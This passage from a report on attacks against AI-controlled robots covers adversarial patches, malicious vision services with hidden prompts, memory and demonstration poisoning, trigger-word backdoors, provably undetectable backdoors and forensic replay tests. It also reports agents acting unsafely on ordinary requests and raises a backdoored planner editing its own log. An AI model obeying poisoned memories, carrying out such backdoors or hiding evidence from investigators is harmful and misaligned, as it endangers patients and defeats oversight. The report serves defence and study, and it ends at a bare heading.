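The explanation is probably incomplete. In Fu and colleagues' own results, a picture of an arm harmed UniVLA and CronusVLA hardly more than a random pattern did. Wang, Xu and Li observed that VLA-Hijack alters the model's representation of the whole image, so part of its effect may come from general disruption. Models built from the same pretrained vision components could also share weaknesses unrelated to arms.

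Still, the evidence makes it misleading to call a patch purely external. The sticker comes from outside, but it exploits a flaw the model learned in training, which is to treat whatever looks most like an arm as the robot's own. This would rarely cause an error in recordings with only one arm in view. Recognising arms is not itself a defect, since a robot that could not do so would struggle to pick up a tube.

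The same weakness can therefore be exogenous or endogenous under the working definition. If an attacker has to supply a specially computed pattern, the threat is exogenous. But suppose two hospital robots work at the same counter, and one mistakes the other's arm for its own. An ordinary object has set off a wrong response already in the weights, so the fault is endogenous and needs no attacker.

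This affects who should fix the weakness. The publisher of a checkpoint could reduce it in every robot derived from that checkpoint, perhaps by training on scenes with two arms. The robot's maker can also test its fine-tuned model against patches designed on the public checkpoint before shipping it. Both measures act on the weights before deployment, even though the threat arrives afterwards.

The argument applies less well to the other three cases. A false pulse would cause a laser scanner to give a wrong reading even in a robot with no learned parts. Training does influence how readily a model follows a notice or a harmful request, but the hospital can limit the damage with rules outside the model that prevent notices from affecting where the robot goes and require a login for orders.

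## When outside tools, memories and data become part of the system

A printed patch stops misleading the hospital robot once someone takes it down. Other threats that arrive during operation persist because the robot saves what it read or its maker trains a new model on what it did. The robot may also depend on parts that its maker did not build and cannot inspect, such as a vision service that runs on another company's computers.

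### A vision model on someone else's computers

Suppose a robot's planner turns "put the tube in the rack" into a list of objects, and a vision model finds each one in the camera image. The robot's maker could rent software for this step from another company. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested what a dishonest supplier could do. Their attack, TrojanRobot, places a malicious module between the planner and the vision model. The module receives the list and the camera image, and normally passes the list on unchanged. When an object the attacker has chosen, such as a yellow CD, is in view, the module alters the list, and the rest of the robot carries out the altered task.

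The researchers built the module in two ways. One was a small model they fine-tuned on 270 examples, so the fault was in its weights. The other was a large general-purpose model with a fixed system prompt, a set of instructions the customer never sees. This version could swap two objects, replace every target with the same object so that nothing useful moved, or substitute an object the attacker had chosen. In both cases the attacker prepared the module and had no access to the robot afterwards.

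| Version of the module | Average attack success in simulators | Average attack success on a real UR3e arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the weights | 38% | 17% |
| Hidden prompt, objects swapped | 86% | 35% |
| Hidden prompt, same object repeated | 86% | 56% |
| Hidden prompt, attacker's object | 90% | 44% |

The averages for the real arm cover four vision models whose results varied greatly. With Qwen-VL-Max, the arm completed 89% of its ordinary tasks without an attack, and the attacker's-object version of the attack worked 83% of the time. With MiniGPT-v2, the arm completed only 31% of ordinary tasks and the same attack never worked, which suggests that less capable robots are also less able to carry out an attacker's task.

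Compressing or blurring the camera image made little difference. Pruning the small model or fine-tuning it on clean data lowered its response to the trigger only from 31% to about 26%. A customer who reaches the model over a network has no access to the weights, and so could not prune or fine-tune it.

The service is a third-party tool for the robot's maker, like the deceptive online map mentioned earlier, so the threat is exogenous and recurs with every reply. The same threat is endogenous for the company that runs the service, because the fault is in its own weights or stored instructions.

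Whether a threat is endogenous or exogenous depends on whose system one is defending, and the classification reflects what each party can do about the threat. The supplier can inspect and replace the model's weights and hidden prompt. The maker can test the model's replies, limit what they can change, or find another supplier. The maker may not know whether the model is still the one it tested, and Liu, Guo and colleagues list model substitution among the risks of cloud services.

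A fairly obvious restriction would be to let the service return the positions of objects but not rewrite their names. Wang, Pan and colleagues did not test this, but it would block the attack in its published form. A malicious service could still return the wrong position for the right name, so the robot would need another way to confirm what it had picked up, perhaps by scanning the barcode on the tube.

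### Tools, skills and the messages between them

Planners often choose tools by reading their descriptions, which attackers can write. A survey of supply-chain attacks on software agents by Shiqi Yang and colleagues divides tool use into three steps. During discovery, a misleading description can make the agent choose the wrong tool. During implementation, the agent may choose the right tool but load code that is malicious or installs other malicious code. During invocation, the agent may use a genuine tool with more authority than the task needs or with harmful settings.

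*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots that use language models, includes similar cases. In one, someone replaces a skill but keeps its trusted name, so when the planner calls "open drawer", the robot does something else. In another, the software carries out any skill the language model requests, even one outside the current mission. The researchers derived these possibilities from the design of such robots, and neither is a reported attack.

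Malicious skills for software agents already exist. ESET, a security company, scanned nearly 800,000 AI skills from March 2026 onwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*. It blocked more than 3,000 (about 0.4%) as malicious and flagged another 25,000 as suspicious. ESET sells protection against such skills and told the magazine that the figures cover AI agents in general, not robots. An installed skill stays until someone removes it, whereas a single reply from an online tool affects only the current task unless the robot saves it.

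Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) as middleware. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), a study of backdoors in robots controlled by language models, explains that the designers of ROS 1 assumed a trusted environment and gave it no built-in security. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages through the SROS2 extension, but a badly configured permission can still let an intruder in. Liu, Guo and colleagues cite work which found that the way secret keys are stored can also remain a weak point when these features are on.

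The link to a cloud model is open to similar attacks. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attacker who intercepts traffic between a robot and its language model. The attacker can alter the sensor data on its way to the model, so that the model makes a reasonable decision about a false scene, or alter the command on its way back. In one example, the attacker replaced the model's command with a contradictory order to continue cleaning.

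Signing messages lets the receiver detect those that have been forged or altered. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine "drive forward" command when a corridor is empty and sending it again when someone is standing there. The signed part therefore has to include a counter or timestamp so that the robot can reject old commands.

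Signing messages protects the path between two components and shows who sent each message, but it doesn't show whether the message is sensible or address faults inside the components. A language model with a backdoor sends correctly formed commands through its normal connection, and *From Prompt to Physical Action* points out that these set off no alarm in the middleware.

### Ten flaws in the Unitree Go2

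The Go2 is a fairly cheap four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree and popular with universities and hobbyists. In December 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues published *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a security analysis of the robot, its phone app and its cloud service. They found ten vulnerabilities, of which only one, the sixth, concerns the AI model.

| Flaw | Access the attacker needs | What it allows |
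|---|---|---|
| 1. Every robot and app uses the same encryption key | Bluetooth range and a copy of the app | Reading and forging set-up messages |
| 2. The opening handshake never changes | Bluetooth range | Posing as the official app |
| 3. The shared key also protects the owner's Wi-Fi password | Bluetooth range | Joining the robot's network |
| 4. The app accepts any security certificate | A position on the network | Reading and altering traffic to the cloud |
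| 5. The robot keeps a default login password | The same Wi-Fi network | Full control of the robot's operating system |
| 6. The chat model refuses requests in English that it accepts in Chinese | Conversation with the robot | Insults and unsafe dialogue |
| 7. The phone app relays commands without checking their source | A malicious app on the owner's phone | Forged movement commands |
| 8. The cloud accepts the first person to claim a robot | The shared key and a serial number | Taking over a new or reset robot |
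| 9. The cloud does not properly check requests to give up ownership | A captured request or a compromised app | Removing the rightful owner |
| 10. A USB connection gives unprotected access to the firmware | Physical access | Copying or replacing the robot's software |

The flaws are worse in combination. An attacker can use the ninth flaw to remove the robot's owner and the eighth to claim the robot, then repeat both steps whenever the owner takes it back. The shared key in the first flaw makes the second, third and eighth possible.

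A perfectly trained model would not prevent any of the other nine flaws, and neither would an action check that the attacker could switch off. Huang and colleagues note that someone who logs in through the fifth flaw could disable safety software, replace the programs that control movement or install a lasting backdoor. The attacker would enter over the network during operation, but their changes would remain after a restart. Replacing a model's weights would create an endogenous threat, while replacing the firmware would be one of the firmware attacks that fit neither class.

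The evidence is stronger for the flaws than for the physical harm that might follow. Huang and colleagues copied the Go2's firmware and showed the unsafe conversation in Chinese, but it produced bad language and no dangerous movement. They argue that a robot whose speech and movement are closely linked could do more harm. They also suggest that the Go2's weaknesses reflect problems across the industry, which an analysis of one product cannot establish.

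### Updates

Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of artificial intelligence, told Computer Weekly that attackers are more likely to go after passwords, cloud services and update channels than the robot itself, because these can give access to many machines at once.

Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that a compromised update can alter a robot's policy, its world model and its safety checker. The checks described earlier are therefore not independent if the checker receives its software through the same channel as the policy, even if it has its own sensors and its own model. Janosik recommends keeping emergency stops and collision avoidance in conventional software with fixed rules. Updating that software through a separate process would protect it further.

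If a robot installs only updates signed by its maker, an attacker cannot compromise it simply by replacing the update file on a server. Like a provenance record, the signature does not reveal poisoning that happened before signing, and it does not help if the attacker controls the signing computer.

Staged roll-outs limit the damage from a bad update. In the earlier example of 5,000 robots, a poisoned checkpoint made each robot swerve about three times a day when it passed yellow bins. If the company had first updated 50 robots, it would have seen about 150 swerves a day and could have stopped before updating the other 4,950. A backdoor that responded only to a rare sticker would probably have passed this trial.

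The company also needs a way to restore the previous version. But an attacker could use this to reinstall old software with a known flaw, so robots should accept an older version only with fresh authorisation from the maker.

### False entries in memory

Some agents save notes after each task and look up relevant ones before the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this process with two operations. In simplified form:

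memory after task t = update(memory after task t − 1, record of task t)

notes for task t = retrieve(memory after task t − 1, request for task t)

An agent's record of a task includes what it observed, so a false statement it reads once can enter its memory and return in later tasks, after the original is gone.

To poison an agent's long-term memory, an attacker must get the agent to write false information to memory, retrieve it for a later request and act on it. The false information can survive even if the agent rewords it when summarising its notes. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the three steps separately. If their success rates were, hypothetically, 80%, 50% and 50%, the whole attack would succeed 20% of the time. A study that counted only cases in which the agent had already retrieved the false information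 would report 50%.

In the best-known experiment, *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked systems including Agent-Driver, a language-model driving system that looks up similar past situations before choosing a manoeuvre. They added 20 false experiences to a memory of about 23,000. Each false experience paired a short trigger phrase with a dangerous action, such as a sudden stop. They optimised the phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve the false experiences and ordinary requests would not. The attacker therefore needs both to write to the memory and to get the phrase into a later request.

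The false entries filled the retrieved set in 81.2% of tests across three agents, for driving, answering questions and handling health records, and the attacker's final effect followed in 62.6%. The "over 80%" success rate in the paper's summary thus refers to retrieval, not harm. For the driving agent, the final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 55–60% of tests, depending on the language model and the retrieval method.

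Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the false memories. In one driving test, a rival attack filled the retrieved set with false entries 12.5% of the time but scored 42.5% for the final effect. Sets that mixed true and false entries may explain part of that gap, and ordinary driving errors may explain more. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the same outcome occurred without an attack, and they did not use a physical vehicle.

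Later studies of software agents suggest that an attacker may need neither direct access to the memory nor a trigger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that enter through ordinary questions or through a web page the agent visits. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of past experience that change an agent's behaviour without any special phrase. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and found an average success rate of about 50%, with higher rates for agents that wrote and read memory more freely. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), few researchers have worked on defences designed for memory.

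Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that a robot with a poisoned memory could repeat an unsafe movement. They also cite measurements in which agents became less safe as they accumulated memories from unrelated tasks, so some of the danger may come from memory itself.

### Poisoned examples for robot code

The closest robot experiments involve worked examples instead of memories. A developer shows a language model a few instructions with matching programs, such as the steps for heating bread in a microwave, and the model writes a program for a new instruction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, altered some of these examples. When the user's instruction contained a certain phrase, the model wrote a program with a hidden defect that took effect only when the robot's camera later detected a chosen object. This attack, the contextual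 backdoor mentioned earlier, requires no access to the model's weights.

The researchers tested this on household planning, control of a robot arm, questions about images and real self-driving vehicles. The defects they introduced could make a robot misbehave, stop working or reveal private information. Wang, Pan and colleagues later ran the same attack in simulators to compare it with their own. It succeeded 84% of the time on average, but the altered robot succeeded at ordinary tasks only 65% of the time, compared with 82% for the unaltered robot. That drop would give a maker good reason to investigate if it tested its robot before and after adding the examples.

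Deleting a false memory or a poisoned example removes the fault only if the robot hasn't used it to create anything else. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that automatic summaries and saved skills can entrench malicious content. If the hospital robot has saved a program that the language model wrote from a bad example, deleting the example leaves the defect in the program. Restarting the robot or replacing its weights would remove neither the example nor the program.

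### Retraining on bad experience

A maker can also use a robot's work as training data, as Diligent does with Moxi. This is risky because imitation learning copies the recorded action without regard to why the robot took it. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that bad feedback could teach a world model, for example, that a blocked action is safe, that a slipped object is stable, or that a robot may enter a restricted area.

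In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) show that very little bad data may be enough to plant a trigger word in a model that controls a robot. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on 320 recordings of a real SO-101 arm putting a Lego brick on a black square, then added one or three recordings that paired an invented word with a fixed arm position. Each result for the trigger word comes from 90 runs, and each result for normal instructions comes from 30.

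| Poisoned recordings added | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

The first row shows that the strange word impaired even the model trained without poisoned recordings, so the recordings did not cause the whole decline in performance. But with three poisoned recordings, the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there, as the attacker had trained it to do. The strange word alone would be unlikely to cause this.

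Three recordings are about 1% of this dataset. Bühler and Schutera calculate that the same share of the 22,900 community recordings used to train SmolVLA would be about 230. An attacker might need far fewer, because experiments on language models suggest that the number needed may stay nearly constant as datasets grow. Nobody knows yet whether this is true for robots.

The researchers made the bad recordings deliberately and added them directly to the training set. The experiment therefore supports the last step of this route, in which a few recordings change the model, but not the earlier steps, in which a robot is misled at work and its maker selects that run for training. Recordings of real mistakes might be less consistent than ones an attacker designed, and so have less effect.

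If training on bad runs does change the system's behaviour, restoring the earlier checkpoint brings back the old behaviour only until the next retraining, so the maker also has to remove those runs from its stored training data.

### Demonstrations from a compromised generator

Some demonstrations used to train robots come from simulators and video-generating models. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that one poisoned generator could contaminate many robot policies whose developers never encountered the original attack.

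As an example with invented figures, suppose an attacker adds 100 false clips to a generator's training data. Each shows a gripper squeezing a yellow-capped tube hard enough to crush it, yet the tube appears undamaged. A robot maker then uses the generator to produce 200,000 demonstrations. If 1% of them show the same false outcome, the attacker's 100 clips have led to 2,000 bad demonstrations. If the maker also uses the generator to test the finished robot, the test may also show the tube undamaged.

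The evidence for this route comes from outside robotics. Liu, Chen and colleagues base their argument on poisoned image generators and backdoors in video generators. Bühler and Schutera cite a study of language models in which poisoned content spread through synthetic training data. None of this shows that a robot would learn a harmful movement in the same way. A generator might not reproduce a rare trigger clearly enough to pass it on, and developers who discard physically impossible clips might remove the poisoned ones by accident.

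Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend checking generated clips for physical consistency and safety, because a model can learn the wrong thing from a clip that looks realistic. If a generator has to be replaced after others have used it, the maker also has to find every dataset that contains its output and every checkpoint trained on those datasets. This is possible only if someone recorded where each demonstration came from.

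### From Monday's notice to Friday's weights

An invented week in the hospital extends the earlier example of a false notice that the robot saves to memory.

On Monday a visitor tapes a notice by the lift, saying that robots should leave laboratory samples on a nearby shelf. The robot reads it, leaves a tube there and marks the delivery as complete. A porter finds the tube and carries it to the laboratory, so nobody complains.

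Early on Tuesday the robot's software condenses Monday's records into notes. One note records that laboratory samples go on the shelf by the lift, but not that this instruction came from a notice. A cleaner then takes the notice down. The robot keeps leaving samples on the shelf, although the instruction is no longer posted anywhere in the building.

By Friday the robot has made 40 of these deliveries. The company collects 4,000 completed runs from its fleet, including these 40, and uses them to train the next checkpoint. The new model may learn to put samples on a shelf near a lift, and would then do so even with an empty memory. Over the weekend the company sends the new model to all 5,000 robots.

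| Day | Where the false rule is stored | Class for the next task | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | On the wall | Exogenous | Taking down the notice |
| Tuesday | In the robot's memory | Endogenous | Deleting the note and anything made from it |
| Friday | In the memory, the training data and the new weights | Endogenous | Deleting the note, removing the 40 runs and restoring the old checkpoint |

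Friday's step is the least certain. The bad runs are 1% of the data, as in the Lego brick experiment, but that experiment used a word that appeared nowhere else. Here, many normal runs would show robots passing similar shelves without stopping, which could cancel the effect.

The effect of training on a run also depends on which instruction the company stores with it. If the company stores the planner's instruction to the arm, "put the tube on the shelf", the recording shows an arm doing what it was told, and training on it does no harm. If the company instead pairs the same movement with the nurse's original request to take the tube to the laboratory, training on it teaches the arm the wrong behaviour.

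A partial clean-up could fail. If the company restored the old checkpoint but left the note in memory, the robot would keep using the shelf and produce new bad runs for the next retraining. If it deleted the note but kept the new weights, the behaviour might continue.

### Controls at each step

On Monday, the most useful control is least privilege, giving each component or source of information only the authority its job requires. The earlier rule that no notice may change a destination is one example. Signed messages make that rule practical because the hospital's ordering system can sign a real change of destination. Signatures alone would not expose the notice, since the camera image that contains it is genuine.

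Tools should also have only the access they need. A vision service needs to report where objects are, but it doesn't need to control the arm. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* identifies the lack of such limits for each mission as a weakness in its own right.

On Tuesday, the robot could keep the new note apart from trusted memory until something else confirms it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* observes that agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying their origin. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend recording each memory's source, giving it an expiry date, controlling who can write it and checking it against other information. A summary would also have to keep the sources of its material. Otherwise "a notice said to use the shelf" becomes "samples go on the shelf", and the robot loses its reason to doubt the instruction.

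Quarantine also makes the robot slow to learn about real changes. If the laboratory moves its collection point, the robot will keep going to the old one until someone confirms the new location. A hospital could require confirmation only for notes that change destinations, permissions or safety rules, and let the robot remember on its own that a corridor is usually crowded at noon.

The company should vet the runs before Friday's retraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues advise keeping robots' logs, human corrections, simulator output and trusted test runs separate, so that a mistake in one does not automatically count as evidence in another. The robot's own record is a poor test of success here because the robot judged each delivery against the false destination. The laboratory's barcode scans would be a better test, because they would show that each tube arrived late or that a porter brought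 it in.

If the company vetted runs only by their outcome, it would miss those in which the robot broke a rule but still completed the delivery. For example, if the notice had sent the robot through a restricted corridor on its way to the laboratory, every tube would still have arrived on time. To catch this, the company would have to compare the route with the hospital's access rules, and keep the original images long enough to find out why the robot had chosen it.

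## Can the origin of a failure be established afterwards?

Suppose the hospital robot knocks a tray of samples off a counter, and nobody can tell whether the fault was already in its weights or came through its camera. The distinction between endogenous and exogenous threats is then little help in choosing a repair or deciding who should pay. Investigators can rule out many explanations by replaying the incident with different weights and inputs, but a backdoor and a well-made adversarial patch can produce the same result.

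### A replay test

The following example and its figures are invented. At the time of the accident, a yellow tag with a printed border was hanging from a trolley near the counter. Investigators have the robot's camera images, joint readings and instruction from that minute. They make a cleaned copy of this input by painting the tag out of the images. They also have the suspect weights from the robot and reference weights from a model that another team trained for the same arm. They rebuild the scene in a simulator, run each set of weights 50 times on each version of the input, and count the runs in which the arm hits the tray.

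| | Recorded input | Cleaned input |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect weights | 46 failures | 2 failures |
| Reference weights | 3 failures | 1 failure |

Removing the tag lowers the failure rate by 88 percentage points with the suspect weights, from 92% to 4%, but by only 4 points with the reference weights. The failure therefore depends on the tag and the suspect weights together. With the tag present, the 95% confidence interval is 81% to 97% for the suspect weights (46 failures) and 2% to 16% for the reference weights (three failures), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The differences between three, two and one failures are small enough to be due to chance.

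A triggered backdoor would produce this pattern. Other causes would usually produce different ones:

| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Both models fail on the recorded input only | A false notice, a patch that works on many models, or a fault that both models inherited |
| Only the suspect weights fail, on both inputs | An implanted fault that needs no trigger, or a trigger that the cleaning missed |
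| Both models fail on both inputs | A hard task, or a bad instruction or false memory that is still in both inputs |
| Neither model fails | Broken hardware, network interference, or something the robot did not record |

If the robot keeps a memory, investigators should also run the test with the memory emptied, which doubles the number of cells to eight.

Some policies always give the same output for the same input, so 50 identical runs would be no more informative than one. Investigators therefore have to vary the lighting or the arm's starting position slightly between runs. They also can't just replay the video, because the recorded images no longer match the arm's position once it moves differently. Painting out the tag might itself change the robot's behaviour, so a sensible control is to paint out an equally large piece of blank wall and check that the failures continue.

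### Separating a backdoor from a patch

The printed border could be an adversarial patch that someone designed for this robot's model. In the patch experiments described earlier, one patch defeated related versions of OpenVLA but barely affected CronusVLA, a model of a different design. If the reference model differed that much from the robot's model, a patch would give almost the same four results as a backdoor.

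A closely related reference model creates the opposite problem. The patch would probably work on both models, but a backdoor in the checkpoint they share would also be in both. Investigators therefore need evidence other than the replay to tell the two causes apart.

| Further evidence | Points to a backdoor | Points to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| The physical tag | Ordinary yellow tags also cause the failure | Only this printed pattern does, and small changes to it stop the effect |
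| Training records | Some recordings pair the tag with a harmful movement | No recording contains anything like it |
| Earlier checkpoints | The failure appears suddenly between two similar versions | Most related versions fail to some degree |
| Retraining without suspect recordings | The failure disappears | The failure mostly remains |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. An attacker can train a backdoor to respond to a peculiar printed pattern, and an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned recordings.

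Earlier checkpoints may be the most useful evidence because they can also show when the fault appeared. If the maker has kept 16 versions, it can test one in the middle, rule out half of them, and repeat. Four rounds will find the first version that fails, provided that the fault stayed in every later one. Suppose version 11 fails three times in 50 runs and version 12 fails 46 times. A patch that fools version 12 would normally fool version 11 too, so a jump this large suggests that the fault entered the weights between them. The maker can then examine the data, staff and suppliers involved in that update.

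### Tracing the training data

Once investigators suspect poisoning, they can look for the recordings responsible. The obvious method is to retrain the model without one batch of data at a time and see when the failure disappears, but this takes a great deal of computation for a model with billions of parameters.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method that needs less computation and starts from a single recorded attack. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model approximately unlearn one group. If the attack still works as well as before, the method rules out that group and divides up the rest, repeating until only the examples responsible for the attack remain. In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96% of all the poisoned examples.

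Those classifiers attach one label to each input, whereas a robot demonstration contains hundreds of movements, so the accuracy may not carry over to robots. The method also needs the training data, which a robot maker that downloaded a checkpoint may not have. Even perfect tracing would identify only the recordings that caused the failure, and it could not always show whether the operator who made them was careless or malicious, because both can produce identical files.

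### Triggers and failures without an attacker

A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody planted. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) explains that this happens when a strong pattern in untampered training data is associated with one label. The robot in the earlier example, which learned to let go of things whenever it saw a yellow tag, acquired its trigger this way. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that such natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as injected ones. Scanning and pruning, which look for signs of tampering, were largely ineffective against them. Hardening the model through further training looked more promising.

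Investigators risk accusing an innocent supplier. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, raises the concern that a natural weakness could make a clean model look tampered with. The replay test has the same limitation. If the other team trained the reference model on different data, a natural trigger would produce the same 46, 3, 2 and 1 failures as a planted one. The training records would then contain only honest recordings in which the tag happened to coincide with a certain movement. The maker would have to retrain the model either way, but it would have a claim against a supplier only if someone had planted the trigger or been negligent.

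Many failures need no trigger. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models as software agents on 55 ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. The requests were vague or urgent, or involved actions the agent could not undo. A safe agent would have checked the situation, done less than the request seemed to allow, or asked a question. The share of tests with unsafe outcomes ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash, and exceeded 34% for nine of the twelve models.

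The average across the models was about 41%, compared with 9% when an attacker hid instructions in material that the agent had to read. The figures show how often an agent can do harm without an attacker, but the tasks were different, so the lower rate under attack does not mean that attackers make agents safer. The evidence comes from office software, not robots. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the runs, including its own, so its lead over the other models deserves some caution.

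A replay test needs cleaned inputs because of these base rates. An investigator who saw only the accident and a suspicious object nearby could easily blame the wrong thing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some implanted faults may be impossible to find by inspection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide certain backdoors from every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

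One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which changes the answer whenever an input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot tell it from the original. Someone with the weights might notice the checker but could not find an input that triggers it. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

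Another construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden repeating pattern. An inspector would have to distinguish pure noise from values of the form

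z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e, keeping only the part after the decimal point

where y is a list of random numbers, s is the attacker's secret, γ sets how quickly the pattern repeats, and e is a little noise. This is the "continuous learning with errors" problem. It is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A variant for another simple network assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of points in a large random network that are all connected to one another.

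With this kind of backdoor, records that appear to show honest training prove little. The maker would also need evidence that the random numbers were truly random, which it could get, for example, by having several independent servers generate them together.

All these assumptions are unproven, but they have survived several advances in 2026. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Because the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, we can infer that one-way functions can still exist.

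The lattice assumption faced two challenges. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Simon announced an efficient quantum attack in August, and that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved nine days later that it could not work. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. A group of cryptographers reported in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices and had strengthened the theory behind them. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, not structured ones, so its assumption appears to stand.

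The planted clique assumption has not been refuted either. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no polynomial-time method is known for finding groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size, which is 1,000 for a network of a million points.

These theorems are less relevant to a hospital robot than the papers' titles suggest. The strongest ones cover small classifiers with a single hidden layer. Every VLA undergoes further training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether those backdoors would survive it.

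They also concern detection before anyone uses the backdoor. In the construction with random numbers, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to any input:

triggered input = clean input + key

An investigator who had the original and triggered versions of an input could subtract one from the other to recover the key, then try it on new inputs. With the signature construction, a single triggered input does not reveal how to make others, but replaying it would still cause the failure. If the robot had saved its input accurately enough, a replay test after the attack could therefore expose a backdoor that had passed every inspection.

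*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training data cannot hide a trigger rule from a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The model has to learn the rule from those labels, so the defender can learn it too. In experiments with four language models, attackers using a simple secret rule reached 86–94% accuracy and defenders reached 85–93%, where guessing would give 50%. With a much more complicated rule, both stayed at about 50%, so the attacker had no working backdoor either.

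In a poisoned demonstration the recorded movement acts as the label, so the result probably extends to attacks such as GoBA, though nobody has tested this on robots. Examples are hard to get because an accident supplies only one, but investigators could make more by running the suspect weights in varied scenes and noting when the arm misbehaves. Kaneko tried a similar approach on language models. It worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but usually failed when ten pieces had to appear together, even with 10,000 examples. A yellow tag should therefore be much easier to identify as a trigger than a combination of an object, a phrase and a starting pose.

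### What the robot has to record

The replay test is possible only if the robot saved the right information. The policy formula, action = π(θ, o, ℓ, m), suggests what that is:

- a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and the versions of all other software
- the original sensor data, from before any defence altered it
- the instruction and its sender, the memories the robot retrieved, and any replies from outside tools
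- the random seed, the proposed action, the action check's decision and the command that reached the motors
- the joint readings that followed

Software versions matter because a model can behave differently depending on the software it runs in. Li, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro an overall security score of 59.0 out of 100 in one agent framework and 43.8 in another, on the same tasks. A replay that used the same weights as the original system but different software might not reproduce the accident.

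Storage limits how much a robot can practically record. Three cameras that each take ten images a second at 640 by 480 pixels produce about 100 gigabytes an hour without compression. A robot could keep the last ten minutes of images and save them permanently when an action check intervenes or someone presses a button. That would preserve the images of the broken tray, but not those of a misdelivery that staff notice two days later. The images also show patients, so the hospital has to decide how long to keep the recordings and who may view them.

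Investigators also need to know how far to trust the log. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates what common safeguards can prove from what they cannot. The model is conceptual and concerns software agents, but the same safeguards would protect a robot's log.

| Safeguard | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Nobody has changed the record since its fingerprint was taken | Whether the record was true |
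| Digital signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest or had authority |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | When the event itself happened |
| Sequence numbers | The stated order of events, and any gaps | What caused what |

None of these reveals an event that the robot never logged. For that, Brömme suggests a simple measure of coverage:

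C = expected events with a valid record ÷ all expected events

The list of expected events has to come from a source other than the log. If the hospital's lift system counted 40 rides by the robot and the robot recorded 38 of them, C is 95% and two rides need explaining. If investigators took the list from the robot's own log, they would find 38 rides out of 38 and miss the other two. Even full coverage would apply only to the kinds of event on the list.

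A VLA that outputs only movements cannot describe what happened in a failure, but a language-model planner can do so fluently and sometimes usefully. In the road-sign experiments described earlier, GPT-4o cited the false sign as its reason for driving on. However, the planner's answer comes from the same weights that may have caused the failure, and Brömme calls such self-reporting "useful, but insufficient". An agent may also have missed the attack. When Li, Wang and colleagues planted malicious rules in agents' memories, GLM-4.7-Flash acted unsafely in 67.3% of tests and showed clear awareness of the danger in only 7.7%, so its account of those runs would probably have left out the cause.

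The recorder should run separately from the policy, with its own keys, and take its data directly from the sensors and motors. If the planner could edit the log, a backdoor in the planner could remove the evidence of its own trigger.

### A fatal crash and a partial replay

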